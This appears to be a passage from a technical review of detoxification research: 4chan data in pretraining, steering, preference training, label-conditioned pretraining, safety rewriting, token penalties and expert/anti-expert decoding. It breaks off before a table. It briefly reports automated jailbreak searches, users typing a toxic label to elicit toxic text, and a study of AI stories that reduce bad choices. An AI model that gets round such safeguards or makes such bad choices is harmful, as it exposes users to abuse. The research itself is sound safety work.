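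| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without detoxification, the 10% model was clearly more toxic, scoring 8 points higher on ToxiGen and 15 points higher on RealToxicityPrompts. Anyone who released such a model without detoxifying it would be releasing a more toxic model, and so would anyone who published the weights of a detoxified version if users could undo the detoxification.

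At each steering strength, the 10% model scored lower than the clean model on both sets of prompts. But the same strength also damaged the 10% model more. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. If the losses use natural logarithms, the probability assigned to each correct token fell on average by about 46% for the 10% model and 24% for the clean model.

Comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. Strong steering left the clean model at a loss of 2.88, and medium steering left the 10% 4chan model at 2.85. At these settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

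With weaker steering, adding toxic text helped on both benchmarks. Weak steering lowered the 10% model's RealToxicityPrompts score to 20.1, with a loss of 2.65. The clean model needed medium steering to reach about the same score, with a loss of 2.72. The advantage on RealToxicityPrompts was modest and disappeared with stronger steering. The weakly steered 10% model also had lower toxicity on both benchmarks, and a lower loss, than MEDA and INST, two methods that label the training text with its toxicity.

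The greater damage at equal strength is surprising if 4chan text makes toxicity easier to separate from other concepts, but the units may explain it. Strength is measured in standard deviations, and activations probably vary more along the toxicity direction in a model trained on both C4 and /pol/. The same setting would then shift that model's activations further.

The researchers measured entanglement only in their toy experiment, so it is unknown whether toxicity was less entangled in the 10% model. The Decoder's *Scientists discover that feeding AI models 10% 4chan trash actually makes them better behaved* presented the toy result as a finding about the language models. The language models provide indirect evidence of less entanglement. Less entanglement should let a developer remove more toxicity for the same rise in loss, as happened on ToxiGen and, with light steering, on RealToxicityPrompts.

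The team also attacked the models with a program that searches for text to add to a harmful request until the model complies. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. This difference of 7.5 points is smaller than its sampling error, which is about 10 points either way.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

Few developers rely on steering. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that steering vectors performed poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning in AxBench, a systematic comparison. The results for these more common methods therefore matter more in practice, and they differ widely.

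In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on examples of good answers. Li and colleagues used general collections of instructions and answers, including some about computer code. The 10% model was then less toxic than the clean one by 1.7 points on ToxiGen and 2.2 on RealToxicityPrompts. This is at best a small gain, because differences of about a point could easily arise by chance with 3,000 prompts, and the 10% model's loss was also slightly higher.

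Preference training had a much larger effect. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general collection not designed to reduce toxicity. DPO barely improved the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts, from 31.2 untreated to 29.7, but it lowered the 10% model's score from 46.1 to 13.0.

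This is the strongest result in the study. The clean model could reach a similar score only with strong steering, which raised its loss to 2.88. After preference training, the 10% model had a loss of 2.73, almost the same as the clean model after the same training. A 5% share of 4chan text was enough to lower the score from 29.7 to 19.9 with no measurable increase in loss (2.70 against 2.71).

The 17-point difference is also the least well explained result. If exposure to 4chan makes toxicity easier to remove in general, supervised fine-tuning should have benefited more than it did. Preference training may benefit more because it uses bad answers as well as good ones, which gives a model that can tell them apart more to learn from. Nobody has tested this on the 4chan models. The researchers also don't estimate how much the scores vary between training runs, so the experiment should be repeated.

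### Why the best share was about 10%

Adding 4chan text probably has two opposing effects. It helps the model recognise toxicity, which makes detoxification easier, but it also makes the model more likely to write toxic text, so there is more to remove. In the steering experiment, the first effect was stronger when 4chan text made up no more than 10% of the training data. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again but stayed less toxic than the clean model.

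The reported optimum of 10% is approximate, and anything from 10% to 15% would fit the results. The researchers tried shares in steps of five percentage points and chose the best by the steered models' scores on ToxiGen. They then reported the model's performance on the same benchmark, among others, which tends to favour the chosen model. After preference training, 15% was slightly better than 10% on ToxiGen (26.9 against 27.5) and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (13.2 against 13.0). At 20%, both scores were worse.

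The 10% figure also depends on what the researchers added. If only 37% of /pol/ posts are toxic, a 10% share of /pol/ text might be equivalent to a 4% or 5% share of purely abusive text. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

### Whether the models learned about toxicity or about 4chan

Text from /pol/ differs from C4 in many ways besides toxicity. It consists of short, informal replies that are full of slang and constantly cover the same political subjects. A model might learn to tell the two sources apart without learning much about toxicity in general.

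Castillo and colleagues describe how this could work for a model trained on two sources, using Wikipedia and Reddit as examples. The probability of the next token is

P(token | text) = Σ P(token | text, source) × P(source | text)

where the sum runs over the sources. The model in effect guesses which source it is reading and continues accordingly. Suppose that after some opening the model gives a 30% probability to 4chan, and that a typical continuation would score 75 for toxicity if it came from 4chan and 30 if it came from C4. The expected score is then 0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 30, or 43.5. An instruction to be respectful could reduce the 30% to nearly zero and the score to about 30. The model would only need to know that respectful text does not come from 4chan.

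This can account for only part of the results. A model that merely stopped imitating 4chan should end up about as toxic as the clean model, but the 10% model ended up less toxic. With the same instruction, it scored 24.8 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.0 for the clean model. After the same preference training, it scored 13.0, compared with 29.7 for the clean model. The 10% model must also have suppressed some of the toxicity that a model learns from C4, so it had apparently grouped C4's toxic text with the 4chan posts.

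The two may still share a style of writing rather than toxicity. Much of the abuse in C4 probably comes from comments and arguments, which resemble forum posts. If training on any forum text gave the model a clear direction for heated, informal argument, steering away from that direction would reduce toxicity too. To rule this out, researchers would have to train another model with an equal amount of harmless forum text. Li and colleagues don't report this control, or a model trained on 2.2 billion extra tokens of C4.

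The experiment could have included a good control. Papasavva and colleagues published a Perspective API score with every post that contains text, and more than 80 million of these posts scored 0.5 or less. One model could have trained on low-scoring posts from /pol/ and another on high-scoring ones. The two sets of posts would have shared a style and a range of subjects and differed mainly in toxicity, at least as Perspective API measures it.

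*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with such a control. In a small corpus made for inexpensive experiments, 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them reduced the model's social bias significantly and lowered its performance slightly. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences lowered performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the reduction in bias depended on the toxicity of the removed text and not just its quantity. The experiment measured the bias of a pretrained model, not how easily developers could detoxify it later, so it does not contradict the 4chan results. It does confirm that toxic text makes a model more biased if no later training corrects for it.

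The choice of forum may also explain why the benefit was larger on ToxiGen. All the hostility in ToxiGen is aimed at minorities, as is much of the hostility on /pol/, whereas RealToxicityPrompts also includes profanity, threats and sexual content. A developer worried about bullying among schoolchildren or sexual harassment would have little reason to expect the same benefit from posts about race and elections.

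ToxiGen is also a flawed test of steering because the researchers fitted their toxicity probes to ToxiGen statements, apparently used the same probes to steer, and then tested the steered models on ToxiGen prompts. They do not say whether they kept the two sets of statements separate. Using ToxiGen for both fitting and testing makes steering look more effective than it would be on unfamiliar text, so RealToxicityPrompts is the fairer test. It should improve the scores of both the clean model and the 10% model, so it need not create a difference between them. The results for prompting and preference training do not depend on the probes.

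No human raters checked the continuations, so some hostility may remain in more polite wording. With strong steering, the 10% model scored an impressive 2.6 on ToxiGen prompts, but its loss rose to 3.23, so its text may no longer make much sense.

### Small models and short training

The models in the experiment are very different from those people use. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, trained the released version of OLMo-1B on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times as many as the clean model had. Li and colleagues also describe a network with 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions, whereas the released version has 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions. A network of the size they describe would have fewer than half a billion parameters, so either the description contains a mistake or the models were smaller than their name suggests.

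The benefit might shrink in larger models, which have more room for rare concepts. Rathi and Radford's medical experiments offer some evidence: filtering out medical words made it harder for probes to separate medical text from other text in small models, but the effect shrank as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Toxicity may not follow the same pattern, because most of the words used in toxic text still appear in filtered training data.

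Longer training could matter too. By Perspective API's count, the 10% mixture contained perhaps 0.9 billion toxic tokens, and a filtered corpus of several trillion tokens may still contain more than that. So whether developers of large models need to add toxic text depends on which matters more, the number of toxic tokens or their share of the corpus. Li and colleagues increased both at once, so their results don't show which matters more.

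### Evidence from the timing of safety data

No one appears to have published a repetition of the experiment with a much larger model or a different forum. Several studies from 2026 test related ideas, mostly with text that pairs something harmful with a good response.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on safe text. For the others, they added harmful web pages, rewritten to explain why the content was harmful, and examples of refusals. Depending on the model, they began adding this material at the start of pretraining, or 20% or 60% of the way through.

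With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to comply with harmful requests. This supports the idea that a model should learn something about harmful subjects, but not that it needs raw abuse, because the other models were trained on text about harm that also taught them how to respond. As in the 4chan experiment, the models with the clearest representations were not the best behaved. Probes separated harmful from safe text best in models that had the text about harm from the start, but with ordinary generation the safest base models were those that received it after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

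Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, ran the kind of controls the 4chan study lacks. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter model already trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of a different kind: ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, discussion of how AI should behave, mathematics, artificial educational text, or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers, and drew partly on RealToxicityPrompts. All six copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference training, meant to make them more helpful.

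After fine-tuning, the six models refused about equally often. Preference training then made them refuse less often, but the drop was smaller for the model trained on safety text. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 24.0 percentage points, compared with 32.2 for the model trained on ordinary web text. Differently filtered web text and mathematics did not reduce the drop, and educational text reduced it only somewhat, so the content of the text explains the result, rather than extra training alone. As in the 4chan experiment, the effect appeared only after later training.

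The safety text worked better when it came last. The researchers trained one model on filtered web text followed by safety text, and another on the same texts in reverse order. Refusals fell by an average of about 21 points in the first model and 36 in the second. Li and colleagues did not test whether the order of their data mattered. If toxic text works the same way, a developer who adds it early in a long run and then trains on clean text might lose most of the benefit.

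Lu and colleagues also varied the amount of safety text relative to the training before it. Adding 500 million tokens of safety text gave about 9 points of protection after 49 billion tokens of other text, 3 points after 504 billion, and 0.5 points after 4 trillion. Even 50 million tokens had a clear effect on the model that had trained on 49 billion. This suggests that the share of safety text matters more than the number of examples, which would make scarcity a concern in very large corpora. Another possible explanation is that models become harder to change late in a long training run.

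The model trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier that judged whether answers were harmful found at most a weak difference between this model and the one trained on web text. The safety-text model had mainly retained a general tendency to refuse, rather than an ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Tice and colleagues likewise found that late data has a large influence. Adding stories of well-behaved AI systems only during the final 10% of training before post-training gave most of the benefit of adding them throughout. Extra stories of misbehaving AI systems had less consistent effects. In the main experiment they led to fewer bad choices after post-training, but when added in other ways, they still led to more bad choices after post-training.

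## Labelling, rewriting or penalising toxic text during pretraining

Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to their training data without labelling them as abusive. A developer can instead put a label in front of toxic text, rewrite it as an explanation or a refusal, or train the model to assign lower probability to the toxic words. Each method aims to let the model learn from toxic text without learning to imitate it.

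### Training with labels

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, called their labelling method conditional training. A program scores each segment of the corpus and puts a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model learns p(text | label), the probability of a text given its label, instead of p(text). When someone uses the model, the "good" label is added before the prompt, so the model continues the prompt as it would a text with that label.

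Conditional training reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, even when an adversary chose the prompt, and the models did as well on other tasks as models with ordinary pretraining. Models trained with the markers throughout were much less toxic than models that saw them only during fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning lasted 1.6 billion tokens. All of these models were very small, with roughly 100 million parameters.

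Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested labels on larger models at NVIDIA. They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective API. Only 4.14% of the samples scored 0.5 or more, while about 35% scored below 0.1. Their first method, MEDA, puts "toxicity: 0.5" in front of samples in the top group and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of samples in the bottom group. Their second, INST, uses a sentence instead, such as "This is a toxic post." Samples with scores in between get no label. They also leave some samples in the top and bottom groups unlabelled, so that the model learns to handle toxic text without a warning.

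Under INST, a forum thread with a toxicity score of 0.7 has a 90% chance of getting a toxic label, while a recipe that scores 0.03 usually gets a non-toxic one. The model then predicts each text token by token, as in ordinary pretraining, but with the label in front. Suppose that 4% of the texts that open with "The referee is an" are toxic, and that "idiot" comes next in 10% of those and 0.1% of the others. A model trained without labels should give "idiot" a probability of about 0.5% (0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 0.1%). With the non-toxic label in front, the probability should be 0.1%.

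In theory, the non-toxic label helps more after a hostile opening. If half of all texts with that opening are toxic, the probability without a label is about 5%, and the label should still reduce it to 0.1%. But samples that begin with abuse rarely get a non-toxic label, so the model has trained on few examples of this combination.

One of Prabhumoye and colleagues' examples begins with a woman whose quest for "facts" includes an assertion about all African-Americans. The ordinary model continued with the claim that they are lazy. With the non-toxic label, the INST model wrote that those in Philadelphia had been treated as equals in voting rights. This continuation is inoffensive but fits the opening less well, because the quotation marks around "facts" suggest that a prejudiced claim will follow.

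The next table shows the share of RealToxicityPrompts prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25. All the models trained on 150 million samples. In the filtered version, harmless samples replaced the toxic ones.

| Training data | Label in the prompt | 357 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 35% | 37% | 35% |
| Filtered | None | 30% | 31% | 28% |
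| MEDA | None | 31% | 34% | – |
| INST | None | 33% | 34% | 30% |
| MEDA | Non-toxic | 17% | 16% | – |
| INST | Non-toxic | 14% | 14% | 11% |

Labels in the training data reduced toxic output less than filtering did, unless the prompt also had a label. With a non-toxic label in the prompt, INST reduced toxic output by 60% or more at every model size, and accuracy on general tests hardly changed. But Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who puts a toxic label in the prompt will get toxic text. INST's labels are ordinary sentences that any user could type.

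The researchers expected filtering to make models worse at recognising offensive text and labelling to prevent this. Their results provide little evidence either way, because the models with up to 1.3 billion parameters scored between 49 and 58 on four tests of detecting offensive language, where guessing gives 50. At 8.3 billion parameters, the ordinary model scored 54.7, the filtered one 61.0 and the INST one 61.7, so filtering seemed to improve recognition, contrary to what Longpre and colleagues found. Replacing the deleted samples may have helped, since a small model's recognition score fell by 8% when the team deleted whole toxic documents without replacing them.

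### What a model can learn from a rare label

A label can improve a model's predictions only by as much information as it contains. If a share *p* of samples is toxic, a correct label contains on average

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. With *p* at 4.14%, this is about 0.25 bits per sample. At a cross-entropy loss of 2.6 per token, which is what Li and colleagues' clean model had, it takes about 7,500 bits to predict a sample of 2,000 tokens. For a typical sample, the model therefore gains almost nothing by learning what the label means. For a toxic sample it can gain up to 4.6 bits, which is still very little.

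The labels worked anyway, probably because there were so many of them. Of the 96 million samples one model trained on, about 3.6 million had a toxic label, or some 7 billion tokens. A developer with a much smaller corpus, or labels for a much rarer kind of abuse, might not get the same result.

Since the model writes under the non-toxic label, it needs many examples of that label as well as the toxic one. In one variation, Prabhumoye and colleagues left the toxic labels alone but cut the share of samples with a non-toxic label from 31% to 3.8%. Putting the non-toxic label in the prompt then reduced toxic output by 27% in the 357-million-parameter model, down from 60%, and by 51% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, down from 64%. The smaller model evidently needed more non-toxic examples. MEDA also reduced toxicity much less when the labels were exact scores such as 0.01 or 0.67, perhaps because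 each score was too rare for the model to learn what it meant.

Castillo and colleagues replaced the two labels with hundreds in Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. They built 844 groups of related features from the autoencoder's 65,536. During pretraining, Mancelle-3B receives a list of some groups that are present in the next stretch of text and some that are absent. The list reaches the model through a separate channel that the text cannot alter, so a user cannot change it by typing a different label.

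This made the control hard to undo. When an automated search looked for wording that would cancel a chosen concept, the concept kept 92% of its strength in Mancelle-3B, but only 26% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, which received the concept as a prompt instruction. The tests covered 50 varied concepts rather than toxicity in particular.

This design tends to exclude rare concepts. Castillo and colleagues dropped every feature that was active in fewer than one in 100,000 segments. If that rate held across the 54 billion tokens of distinct text in the training data, a feature could appear in about 2,000 segments and still be left out. They then kept the groups that best covered the corpus, which again favours common subjects. The corpus, FineWeb-Edu, is a selection of educational web pages that probably contains little abuse. General hostility might pass both filters, but a particular slur or coded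 phrase might not, and the developer would then have no control over it.

### Rewriting harmful text as lessons and refusals

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined filtering, rewriting and labelling to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). A language model rewrote texts that scored 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters or conversations suitable for schoolchildren. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. Texts that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The team then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

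After pretraining, every model received the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusals. All of them then refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences appeared when the team trained the models further on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The attack success rates below were measured after this further training. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row before it.

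| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Average on nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only texts that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten unsafe texts | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals | 25.1% | – |
| With moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| With harmfulness tags | about 8% | – |

The attack success rate measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, such as requests for help with hacking or fraud. A polite, accurate guide to committing fraud counts as a successful attack, but an insult in reply to a harmless question doesn't count, so the table doesn't show which model would be the least rude.

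The moral lessons produced the smallest gain in Maini and colleagues' results, although the paper describes it as the largest. The lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for the rewritten texts and 8.5 for the refusals, and their effect was also the smallest in proportion to the rate that remained. The refusal dialogues could easily have helped without improving the model's understanding of harm, because they are direct practice for the test.

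The second row is the most relevant to scarcity. A model trained only on the safest texts complied with more harmful requests than one trained on raw web text, which Maini and colleagues attribute to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested two models from the same project. The filtered model was more easily led by examples of compliance.

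But the safest subset excludes much more than abuse. Under the scoring rules, a text gets at least 1 point for a "damn" or a casual mention of a stressful topic. It gets 2 for a sarcastic remark, mild medical or legal advice without a disclaimer, or a brief mention of politics or religion, and 3 for a brief mention of weapons, crime or self-harm. An election report, a page of home remedies and a history of a war could all be excluded. A model trained without such pages has read little about how weapons and fraud hurt people, and this may affect whether it refuses harmful requests more than never having read an insult. The general tests would not reveal the gap because they mostly cover reasoning, mathematics and everyday knowledge.

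A better test of the scarcity argument would remove only the texts that scored 4 or 5. Maini and colleagues did not train a model this way, but their results show that the removed texts do not have to be restored in their original form, since rewritten versions more than made up for the damage from removing them.

### Tags inside the text

For the last row of the table, the team inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random into unsafe passages only, at about 5% of positions. Conditional training instead puts one marker at the start of a text.

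Because the model is trained to predict the tags like any other token, it has to learn to recognise unsafe text. The best prediction is about a 5% chance that the next token is a tag in a clearly unsafe passage, and zero in a clearly safe one. The model thus learns to estimate how harmful the current text is, and each unsafe passage gives it 100 chances to improve that estimate instead of one.

A program can use the estimated probability of a tag to filter text while the model writes. At each step, it compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by a tag. From the rest, it keeps those to which the model assigns the highest probability. The program always discards half the candidates, which is wasteful when all of them are harmless and offers little protection when all of them are harmful.

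The tags reduced the attack success rate by more than half, the largest proportional improvement in the table. Introducing them only in fine-tuning worked less well, leaving the rate at about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that the tags have to be there from the start, as Korbak and colleagues had concluded about their markers. But the comparison overstates the effect of timing, because the model with late tags had ordinary pretraining and so also lacked the rewritten texts, the refusals and the moral lessons. Late tags reduced the rate by about a quarter from the 38.8% for raw web text, which is a fairer baseline.

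### Good examples alongside bad ones

Tice and colleagues' study of stories about AI also suggests that explanation works better than removal. Adding stories of well-behaved AI systems reduced bad choices much more than filtering out most discussion of AI did. Doing both worked about as well as adding the stories alone. The advantage lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the added stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

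Tice and colleagues note that many of the added stories show an AI considering a harmful act and then rejecting it. These stories expose the model to the temptation and the reasons for resisting it, both of which are missing from the filtered model's training data. The researchers see a parallel with the work of Maini and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, in which models also benefited from some exposure to what they were supposed to avoid.

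The team generated about 2,800 stories of good behaviour for each question in the set they were written to match. It would be hard to do this for every kind of abuse. Training on the stories also lowered scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Rewriting toxic wording while keeping the meaning

Maini and colleagues changed what unsafe texts said, whereas *Detoxification for LLM* describes HSPD, a method that tries to preserve the meaning and change only the toxic wording. HSPD uses two language models. The researchers train the smaller one on hate speech until it writes hate speech well, and they instruct the larger one to rewrite a toxic text politely. At each step, a program compares the two models' predictions and suppresses the tokens that the hate-speech model favours most strongly relative to the larger model. When the models disagree more, the program suppresses more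 tokens and suppresses them more strongly.

The program produces several versions of each text and gives each one the score

*λ*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *λ*)*s*

where *t* is its toxicity according to the Detoxify classifier, *s* is its similarity in meaning to the original, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. In the main experiment *λ* was 0.5. A version with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.85, so it beats a more faithful version with a toxicity of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.95, which scores 0.825.

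The method lowered the toxicity probability of GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, from 0.54 to 0.18. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts, here from ToxiGen, that lead to at least one toxic continuation in 25. The headline result is a smaller fall, from 0.42 to 0.18, because it compares the method with the best rival methods instead of the untouched model. On hostility towards disabled people, a category missing from the rewritten texts, the probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

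The paper emphasises cleaning pretraining data, but its researchers rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned already trained models on the result, rather than pretraining a model on cleaned text. Pretraining on a whole corpus with its toxic passages rewritten might have a different effect, especially if those passages made up only a small percentage of the corpus.

The hate-speech model produced most of the benefit. When the researchers relied on the instruction to rewrite politely, without that model, the toxicity probability of GPT2-XL fell only to 0.48. With the hate-speech model and a single attempt at each text, it fell to 0.26. To remove toxicity from the training data, they first needed a model that had learned a great deal about toxicity from labelled examples.

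The method also damaged the models' writing. For Meta's LLaMA2-7B, perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4 and the variety of three-word phrases in its output fell by about half. *Detoxification for LLM* acknowledges that the models may have become more cautious and formulaic, and that rewriting can lose sarcasm and emotional force.

Preserving the meaning of hate speech is also of doubtful value. A claim that some group is inferior is still hateful when it is politely worded. If Detoxify misses polite hostility, it will accept such a rewrite and later give a low toxicity score to the output of a model that has learned from it.

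### Penalising the tokens that teach toxicity

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, left the text unchanged and altered the training objective instead. They first used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one piece of its training data counted slightly more, without training the model again. Their score for a token is in essence

−(*g*ₜ − *g*ₛ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*

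*L* is the loss on the token, and its gradient ∇*L* shows how the loss changes as the model's parameters change. *H* describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves. The product −*H*⁻¹∇*L* estimates how the parameters would shift if the token had more weight in training. The vectors *g*ₜ and *g*ₛ are the average directions of parameter change that would make toxic and safe completions, respectively, more probable. A token scores high if learning to predict it pushes the model towards toxic completions and away from safe ones.

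Subtracting the safe direction was important because an earlier version that skipped this step gave high scores to documents full of punctuation and words such as "the". Removing the top 10% of those documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced toxicity by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

The final method selects up to 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of those with high scores, and reverses the training objective for them. The loss on a text becomes

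−Σ log *p*(other tokens) + *λ* Σ log *p*(selected tokens)

with *λ* set to 1. The first sum rewards the model for predicting ordinary tokens, as usual. The second penalises it for predicting the selected ones. If the model gives an insult a probability of 10%, ordinary training would raise that figure, whereas this training lowers it. The insult nevertheless stays in the text, and the model reads it when predicting what comes next. It can therefore still learn how people respond to insults, which it could not do if a filter had deleted them.

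Penalising selected tokens reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 59% to 6.5% in a billion-parameter model trained on a small sample of OpenWebText. Replacing toxic texts with clean ones reduced it only to 36%, and preference training only to 43%. Implicit hostility, as measured by a classifier, also fell with the penalty, from 56% to 23%. However, perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2. This may be because making a selected token less probable always lowers the loss further, however improbable the token already is.

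Coalson and colleagues also looked for a toxicity direction in the penalised model's activations. Shifting the activations one way along this direction had no effect, but shifting them the other way made the output toxic for every prompt. The researchers infer that the model had learned a direction that suppresses toxicity. Elsewhere they write that their models lack toxic directions, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The simpler reading is that the penalised model still represented toxicity and had learned to avoid it. However, a large shift can also produce gibberish that a classifier mistakes for abuse.

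Unlike the labels and tags, the penalty also worked when added after pretraining. Training finished models with it on about 400 million more tokens reduced toxicity almost as much as using it from the start, and raised perplexity by no more than 0.5%. This counts against the general claim that developers have to deal with toxicity during pretraining.

### Finding the toxic text

All these methods need an existing way to recognise toxic text. Coalson and colleagues first tried to collect toxic examples from the model they were studying, but it produced them too rarely and with too little variety. They instead used Detoxify to select about 10,000 toxic examples from RealToxicityPrompts. Calculating the influence scores is also slow. For a billion tokens, it took 145 hours on a powerful graphics processor with a billion-parameter model, or 7.5 hours with a much smaller model and some shortcuts.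 Selecting text with the small model worked nearly as well, but at that rate a trillion tokens would still take 7,500 hours.

Maini and colleagues met the same scarcity when they built their safety classifier, because most pages in FineWeb are harmless. They added 3,000 posts from 4chan, 3,000 hateful statements from ToxiGen and 3,000 toxic comments from Jigsaw's data to 30,000 of those pages. In the larger versions of the classifier, they also weighted errors on unsafe examples 100 times as heavily as errors on safe ones. They then scored each text with both this classifier and a language model and used the higher score. Both the weighting and the use of the higher score catch more unsafe text but cause more false alarms. Some of the language models they tried rated harmless text far too high. One gave an article about motorised sunglasses 4 out of 5 for a possible suggestion of self-harm.

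Such errors do less harm when a developer labels text instead of deleting it, because the text stays in the corpus. But with the filter in the earlier example, only 27% of the documents labelled toxic would be toxic. If the rest often mention minorities or use African American English, a model may learn to avoid both when it writes under the non-toxic label. Leaving doubtful texts unlabelled, as MEDA and INST do, should reduce the problem.

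A classifier can also miss toxic text, such as a coded antisemitic phrase. Documents that contain the phrase then get no warning, rewrite or penalty. INST might even label them non-toxic, and the model would then learn the phrase as an example of acceptable writing.

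## Choosing toxic examples for detoxification training

A developer can also leave the pretraining corpus alone and later use toxic text as examples of what the model should not write. Some methods for doing this need only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, so the rarity of toxic text on the web is less of an obstacle. The developer still has to choose the examples, and experiments give fairly good guidance on some parts of that choice and very little on others.

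### Subtracting a toxic model's predictions

One approach is to train a second model on toxic text and run it while the main model generates text. A program then lowers the main model's probability for words to which the second model assigns a high probability.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on online comments. One copy, the anti-expert, trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. The other, the expert, trained on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. The program makes the probability of each token proportional to

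*P* × (*P*⁺ / *P*⁻)ᵅ

where *P* is the main model's probability, *P*⁺ the expert's and *P*⁻ the anti-expert's, and *α* sets the strength. The researchers used a strength of 2. If the anti-expert considers a word five times as likely as the expert does, the word loses 96% of its probability, before the program rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. A word that both consider equally likely is unaffected.

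The method can catch hostility that a word list would miss. In the researchers' example, the anti-expert gives "her" more weight than "his" as the next word after "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", though neither word is offensive in itself.

GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and at least one was toxic for 52.0% of the prompts. Adding the expert and anti-expert reduced this to 12.8%. The expert alone produced toxic text for 46.4% of the prompts, so fine-tuning on clean comments achieved little without the anti-expert. Crowdworkers who compared single continuations saw a smaller improvement, judging the detoxified text less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than the reverse. Most single continuations from either model are harmless, which limits how large that difference can be.

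Liu and colleagues also tried the anti-expert without the expert. This lowered the figure to 19.1% but raised the text's perplexity to 52.0, compared with 32.4 for the full method and 25.5 for GPT-2. The anti-expert learned the style of online comments as well as their toxicity, and subtracting it alone probably removes both. An expert trained on harmless comments from the same source cancels out the style.

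The method needs little data. With about 650 toxic comments, less than 0.4% of the full set, it roughly matched the strongest earlier method that the researchers tested, and more comments improved it further. But GPT-2's pretraining data already included a good deal of toxic web text, so the 650 comments may have been enough only because they brought out something the anti-expert had learned in pretraining. Liu and colleagues did not try an anti-expert pretrained on strictly filtered text, which would better test whether scarcity matters.

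This method can work even if the main model lacks a clear representation of toxicity, because the anti-expert supplies one. The same pair of helpers lowered the figure for a small version of GPT-3 from 51.5% to 11.1%, although the researchers could see only its most probable next tokens. A developer could therefore filter the main corpus and confine the toxic text to a small helper. However, generating each token requires running three models instead of one.

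### A rule based on differences

Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, used whole web documents instead of comments. They ranked a third of OpenWebText by toxicity score and trained copies of the smallest GPT-2 on the most toxic 5% or 2%. For each possible next word, a program subtracts the toxic model's probability from the original model's. If the difference *d* is negative, it multiplies the original probability by

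exp(100 × *d*)

and otherwise it leaves the probability alone. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.02 in the original model and 0.05 in the toxic one. The difference is −0.03 and the factor is exp(−3), or about 0.05, which cuts the word's probability to about 0.001 before rescaling.

Because the rule uses differences instead of ratios, it does little to suppress rare words. If a slur has a probability of 0.0002 in the original model and 0.002 in the toxic one, it is ten times as likely in the toxic model but loses only 16% of its probability under the rule. A harmless word that rises from 0.30 to 0.33 loses 95%. The ratio in DExperts has the opposite tendency, which seems preferable when the aim is to suppress many insults that are each improbable.

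The researchers tested the method on 1,225 prompts that had led every model in Gehman and colleagues' study to write toxic text. The table shows how often the continuations were toxic, with and without the subtraction. In the second and third rows, the original model had first received further training on the least toxic documents.

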